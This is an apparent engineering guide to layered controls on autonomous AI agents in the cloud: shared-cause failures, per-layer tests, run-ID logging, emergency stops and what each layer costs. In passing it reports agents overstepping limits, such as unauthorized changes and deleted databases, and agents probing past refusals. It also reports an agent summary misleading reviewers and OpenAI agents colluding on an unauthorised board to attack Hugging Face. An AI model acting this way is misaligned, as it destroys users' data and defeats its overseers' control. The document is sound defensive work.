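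Automatic summaries can present disputed claims as fact. *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor labelled as AI-generated, states that Kiro made "unauthorized changes" and counts at least two AWS outages. It mentions Amazon's explanation but presents the agent's role as established. According to the *Financial Times*, engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes, and Amazon denies that the second event affected AWS.

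Cyera sells products for monitoring and protecting AI systems, so it benefits if readers find the number alarming. That gives it a reason to count broadly, even if every case is real. A reader would want to know how it handled duplicates, near misses and disputed causes before relying on the total.

Collections of accidents are also poor evidence about which control works best, because a deletion that a permission limit blocked seldom becomes a news story. If every recorded case lacked separate accounts, for example, separate accounts might prevent accidents, or it might just be that few teams use them. To tell which, researchers would need records from teams that had no accident.

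Cloud providers are in a better position to collect such data. A provider that labels agents' requests could count the deletions that agents request, the ones its controls block and the ones customers later reverse. Railway's 48-hour window could supply some of this data, since each cancelled deletion is probably a mistake that somebody caught in time.

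## How several layers fail together, and how to test them

DataTalks.Club and PocketOS each had backups, but in both accidents the same request deleted the database and removed the customer's access to the backups. Controls on an agent can also fail together. Three layers protect much better than one only if they miss different requests, and the number of layers doesn't show whether they do.

### Why three layers may protect no better than two

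Suppose three layers check every request, and each misses 10% of the harmful ones. If the misses are independent, a harmful request has a 0.1% chance (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) of getting past all three.

Reliability engineers have a simple way to include shared causes, called the beta-factor model. K. N. Fleming proposed it in the 1970s for redundant safety systems, and nuclear engineers still use it. The model assumes that a fraction β of each layer's failures comes from a cause that disables all the layers at once, and that the rest are independent. If each of *n* layers misses a harmful request with probability *q*, then

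chance that all layers miss ≈ β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)ⁿ

If each of three layers fails 10% of the time, and a tenth of each layer's failures share one cause, the probability that all three fail together is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.09³ = 0.010729, or about 1.07%. That is almost 11 times the 0.1% for three independent layers, and slightly worse than the 1% for two independent layers.

| Layers | No shared causes | 1% of failures shared | 10% of failures shared |
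|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.08% | 1.81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.20% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 1.01% |

If a tenth of failures are shared across layers, adding a fourth layer lowers the chance that all the layers fail only from 1.07% to 1.01%. Keeping three layers and halving the shared fraction lowers it to 0.59%.

All these inputs are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Nuclear engineers can estimate β from operating records, but software has little comparable data, so 1.07% isn't a forecast for any real set of controls.

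The model also assumes that misses are random. But a rule that doesn't check for public buckets misses every one, and an agent that tries other methods after a refusal may eventually find the gap. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that agents could discover and exploit weaknesses in a configuration, DIGIT reports. In addition, *n* should include only the layers the request passes through. For the job that contacts an unlisted host, *n* is 1 because the request passes through only one of the six kinds of control.

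### Causes that several layers share

An administrator role is often the broadest shared cause of failure. Suppose one role can edit the gateway's rules, remove a service control policy (SCP) and change the firewall's list. If a developer lends that role to an agent, or leaves its key in a file the agent can read, all three layers depend on the agent not misusing it. Using a separate role for each job fixes this, provided no one laptop holds the credentials for all three.

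A policy repository can have the same effect if it holds the rules for tool calls, Terraform plans and Kubernetes objects. An agent with write access to it could weaken all three layers with one change.

Layers can fail together when they share a faulty rule. If the gateway, the plan check and the SCP all protect only databases tagged `critical`, all three allow the agent to delete the untagged old database. A team that uses AWS Greenlight for both a gateway and an agent's sandbox could also have the same mistake in both. Layers are safer when they rely on different facts. For example, the plan check can use the tag to decide who has to approve a deletion, while the SCP denies all database deletions, regardless of how the databases are tagged.

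A wrong environment label can weaken several layers at once, even when every rule is correct. If someone marks a production account as `test`, the gateway allows more tools, the pipeline skips human approval and the central administrators attach looser SCPs. The old database in the test account has a milder form of this problem. At least one protection for valuable data, such as deletion protection on the database itself, should not depend on the environment label.

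An outage can disable several checks at once. Suppose the gateway and the cluster's admission webhook both query the same policy server. If the gateway fails open and the webhook's failure setting is `Ignore`, both let requests through when the server stops. If both fail closed, someone may switch them off to get the agents running again.

A mistake by the agent can also undermine more than one check. HashiCorp warns that an agent can confidently reason its way to a wrong change that still passes its own checks, and the agent's summary can then mislead the reviewer.

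A team can look for shared causes of failure by recording, for each layer, who can change it, where its rules come from, which labels it relies on and what happens when its service is unavailable. Any answer that two layers share needs further investigation.

### Testing each layer in a disposable account

A control can look correct in its settings but do nothing, as happened when some of AWS's old denials silently stopped working. To find out, a team has to send a forbidden request and check which control, if any, blocks it.

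The test account should be in the organisation, under the same SCPs as the agent's usual account, and contain nothing of value. The team copies its normal rules there and creates an empty bucket, an empty database and a small cluster. The team also needs its own internet host that isn't on the approved list. The tests should use the agent's ordinary role, because an administrator's role may be exempt from some rules.

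Each layer needs a separate test, with any earlier layer that would block the request turned off. Otherwise the plan check would stop the database deletion before it reached the service control policy (SCP), and the team wouldn't learn whether the SCP would have blocked it.

| Layer | Turned off for the test | Harmless forbidden request | Evidence of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy engine | Nothing | Create an empty bucket in a second disposable account that the rules exclude | The gateway reports a policy refusal, and the tool receives no call |
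| Plan checks | Policy engine | Delete the empty database through Terraform | The run stops before the apply and names the rule |
| Cloud permissions | Policy engine, plan checks, deletion protection | Delete the empty database by direct call | AWS reports an explicit denial, and the database still exists |
| Admission control | Policy engine, manifest scans | Start a privileged container that exits at once | The API server rejects the pod and names the policy |
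| DNS filter | Nothing | Look up the team's own host | The filter blocks the query |
| Network firewall | DNS filter | Connect to that host without sending data | The host records no connection |
| Quota | Policy engine, plan checks | Start one small machine more than the quota allows | The provider returns a quota error |

Before each forbidden request, the team should send a similar permitted one and confirm that it works. If the agent's credential has expired, every request will fail, and all the layers will appear to pass the test.

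A layer passes if it refuses the request for the expected reason, the resource is unchanged and a log records the refusal. If a later layer refuses the request instead, nothing bad has happened, but the layer under test has still failed.

For a fixed rule, one refusal is good evidence about that exact request, though a different region or route needs its own test. A check that relies on an estimated score needs many more tests. By the 3/*n* rule, 30 refusals in a row are still consistent with a miss rate of up to about 10%. To show that three layers together miss no more than 0.1%, a team would need about 3,000 harmful test requests without a single miss. That result would apply only to the conditions during the test, which might not include an outage that affects several layers at once.

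It is therefore more useful to turn all the layers back on and cause one shared fault at a time:

1. Stop the policy service, then send a permitted and a forbidden request to each layer that uses it. A layer that fails closed refuses both. If a layer fails open, another has to refuse the forbidden request.
2. Give the account the wrong environment label and repeat the forbidden requests. Count how many layers now allow them.
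3. Use the agent's role to try to change a harmless test rule in the policy repository, a test SCP and the list of exceptions. All three attempts should fail.

These tests should pass only if no single fault lets through a request that could do permanent harm. A team might accept a weaker standard for requests that create surplus machines, because it can stop those machines later.

Testing a budget action takes longer because of the billing delay. Suppose the team sets a threshold of $1 and, at 8 am, starts a machine that costs $0.10 an hour. Spending passes the threshold at 6 pm. If the machine stops at 5 am the next day, the delay is 11 hours and the extra cost is $1.10. With eight GPU machines that together cost $320 an hour, the same delay would cost $3,520.

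The budget test passes if the machine has stopped and the delay is no longer than the team assumed when it chose its real threshold. An email reporting success isn't enough. The delay depends on when the billing system next updates, so the team should repeat the test from several starting times and plan for the longest delay.

Layer tests take little enough effort to run automatically after any change to the rules, roles, network, agent tools or model. It also makes sense to run the full set monthly, since a provider can change how a control works without the customer changing anything. Outage and budget tests take more effort, so once a quarter is probably enough. The NCSC advises organisations to validate their isolation settings regularly, but the intervals given here are only suggestions.

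### Joining the records of one change

After an accident, investigators need to know what the agent requested, what the policy engine decided, who approved the change and what the cloud provider did. These facts are usually in different logs. Matching log entries by time is unreliable when an agent makes thousands of calls in seconds, so the entries need a shared identifier.

The program that starts the agent can create a run ID and pass it to the gateway and the pipeline. The model shouldn't supply the ID, because it could leave the ID out or reuse an old one. When the pipeline requests temporary AWS credentials, it can put the ID in the session name, which appears in AWS's activity log with each call. Sample code from AWS uses the fixed name `agent-data-reader`, which identifies the kind of work but not the run.

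For the database deletion that a reviewer rejected, the joined record might look like this:

```json
{
  "run_id": "gpu-batch-0142",
  "request": {"user": "dev-17", "agent": "provisioner", "tool": "start_run"},
  "decision": {"result": "allow", "rules_version": "a41c"},
  "approval": {"reviewer": "dba-3", "plan_hash": "9f2e", "result": "rejected"},
  "cloud_events": []
}
```

The gateway allowed the run because the run only requested a plan. The hash identifies the exact plan the reviewer saw. An approval tied only to a code change is weaker evidence, because Terraform can produce a different plan from the same code if the infrastructure has changed. HCP Terraform already keeps the plan, policy results, approval and apply together, so its customers mainly need to add the agent's request and the cloud log.

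The empty list at the end could mean that AWS received no calls to change anything, or that nobody turned on the relevant logging. Several other gaps can make a complete record impossible:

- An agent with a shell uses the developer's credential. The cloud log shows the developer's role, and there is no tool call or policy decision to match it with.
- Several agents share one role and one session name.
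- A cluster controller makes the cloud call with its own credential. The log then names the controller, and the trail ends there unless the controller copies the run ID onto the cloud resource.
- The agent can edit the logs, or the logs expire before anyone notices the damage.

Nobody can reliably recover an identifier that no system recorded. A good test is to pick one deletion from the disposable account's log and ask a colleague who wasn't involved to trace it back to the developer's request.

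Delta Air Lines says it links each of its agents' actions to the person who requested it, and can replay an agent's whole run to find the cause of a problem, according to HeadTopics' *AWS 재인벤트 2026, 델타항공과 콕스 오토모티브 AI 안전 시스템 공개*. A replay is good evidence only if it uses the saved inputs and outputs, because the model may answer differently if it runs again.

### Emergency stops

An emergency stop is for an agent that the other controls have failed to contain. Delta built one into the gateway of its agent platform. Delta's chief architect, Brittany Doncaster, says it blocks traffic to an agent within seconds if evaluation scores cross a threshold, MarketBeat reports. According to HeadTopics, a moderately low score only triggers a warning, and the stop can cut off one agent or all of them.

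This description comes from the company itself, at an AWS conference, and includes no test results. Delta's agents also work under human supervision and do jobs such as changing bookings. Still, a cloud team could copy the basic design, in which the switch sits outside the agent and works without a person having to notice a problem first.

A switch that depends on scores can't trip until the agent gets a bad score. An agent may perform well until the request that deletes the database, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. Such a switch is more useful against an agent whose work gets worse over several minutes or hours.

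Blocking traffic to an agent may also leave its work running. A Terraform apply can continue in the pipeline, and the eight GPU machines keep costing money. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* says that stopping an agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already sent. The article also cites NCSC advice that an emergency stop may need to restrict network access and cut the agent's link to the infrastructure running its model. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, that advice dates from August 2026 and is interim, so the formal guidance may differ.

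For the agent in the running example, a full stop would have four steps:

1. Deny every action to the agent's role, including actions that use credentials already issued. This covers the shell as well as the gateway.
2. Block the agent's outbound connections, including the one to its model.
3. Cancel its waiting pipeline runs, suspend its cluster jobs and stop the machines it created. Someone should decide whether to interrupt an apply that has already started, since that can leave the infrastructure half finished.
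4. Use the joined records to find out what changed before the stop.

IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the questions of who has authority to stop an agent and which services depend on it. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert recommends giving each agent workload its own identity so that a company can revoke its access individually. It makes sense to let any on-call engineer stop an agent but require a second person to approve restarting it.

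The ability to stop agents also needs testing. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill" to check that an agent told to stop has lost its access and stopped acting, and argues that the drill must include agents working together. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. A test of one agent wouldn't have revealed the problem. These were research systems with reduced safeguards, though, so ordinary coding assistants may behave very differently.

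In the disposable account, a team can run three agents that each write the time to the empty bucket once a second, one through the gateway, one from a shell and one through a cluster job. After someone triggers the stop, each agent's last entry shows how long its route stayed open. The drill passes if all the entries end within the team's time limit and none resume, as they might if the cluster replaced a stopped pod. An agent that makes 50 calls a second can still make 1,000 calls if the stop takes 20 seconds.

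### What each added layer costs

Every layer refuses some good requests. Suppose three layers each wrongly refuse 2% of them, independently. Together they refuse 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. If a task needs 20 requests, the chance of at least one wrong refusal is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%. These rates are assumptions too, and few measurements exist to replace them. Agent-Sentry, the research monitor, interrupted about one in 20 harmless benchmark runs, but it is a different kind of control from a fixed rule.

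With the 10% shared fraction from the earlier calculation, a fourth layer would stop about 66 more of every 100,000 harmful requests. If it also wrongly refused 2% of good requests, which normally far outnumber harmful ones, it could block up to 2,000 of every 100,000. Those refusals may be acceptable if the layer prevents database deletions, but they would be hard to justify for a rule about machine names.

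Testing a proposed rule against recorded calls, as Greenlight does, is a practical way to find false refusals before turning the rule on. The team still has to judge each call, because some recorded calls were mistakes. The records also can't include tasks the agent hasn't attempted.

Most automated checks add little delay compared with waiting for a person, but building the controls takes time. MarketBeat reports that Cox Automotive paused its broader AI rollout to build identity controls and guardrails, and that the company says its 8,000-person engineering team now works 40% faster. Doncaster says Delta also asked its developers to pause at first and can now move faster. Neither company compares its results with a rollout that skipped the controls, and AI tools may account for much of Cox's gain.

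More layers also create more chances for contradictory rules. An expiry program might have to delete every temporary resource after ten hours while an SCP denies all database deletions, so a temporary database stays and keeps costing money. Even with Greenlight's conflict check, somebody may have to compare the gateway's rules with SCPs, plan checks and admission rules. Six layers make 15 pairs that could conflict, and a seventh adds six more.

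Rules need updating as the work changes. Help Net Security reports that Greenlight can propose updates based on records of recent agent activity, and a team then reviews the proposals. This saves drafting time, but it risks allowing behavior just because it is common. If agents have started too many machines all month, a rule based on that month's activity might allow them to continue.

Exceptions tend to last because removing one brings no visible benefit. Someone exempts a resource on Friday to finish an urgent release, everything works on Monday, and the exemption stays. An expiry date in the rule itself solves this without relying on anyone's memory. In Rego, it could look like this:

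```rego
exempt if {
    some e in data.exceptions
    e.resource == input.resource
    time.now_ns() < time.parse_rfc3339_ns(e.expires)
}
```

An exception with no date never applies, because the last condition is then undefined. The exception list needs the same protection as the rules, so the agent can't extend its own exceptions. If a team keeps renewing the same exception, the rule probably needs changing.
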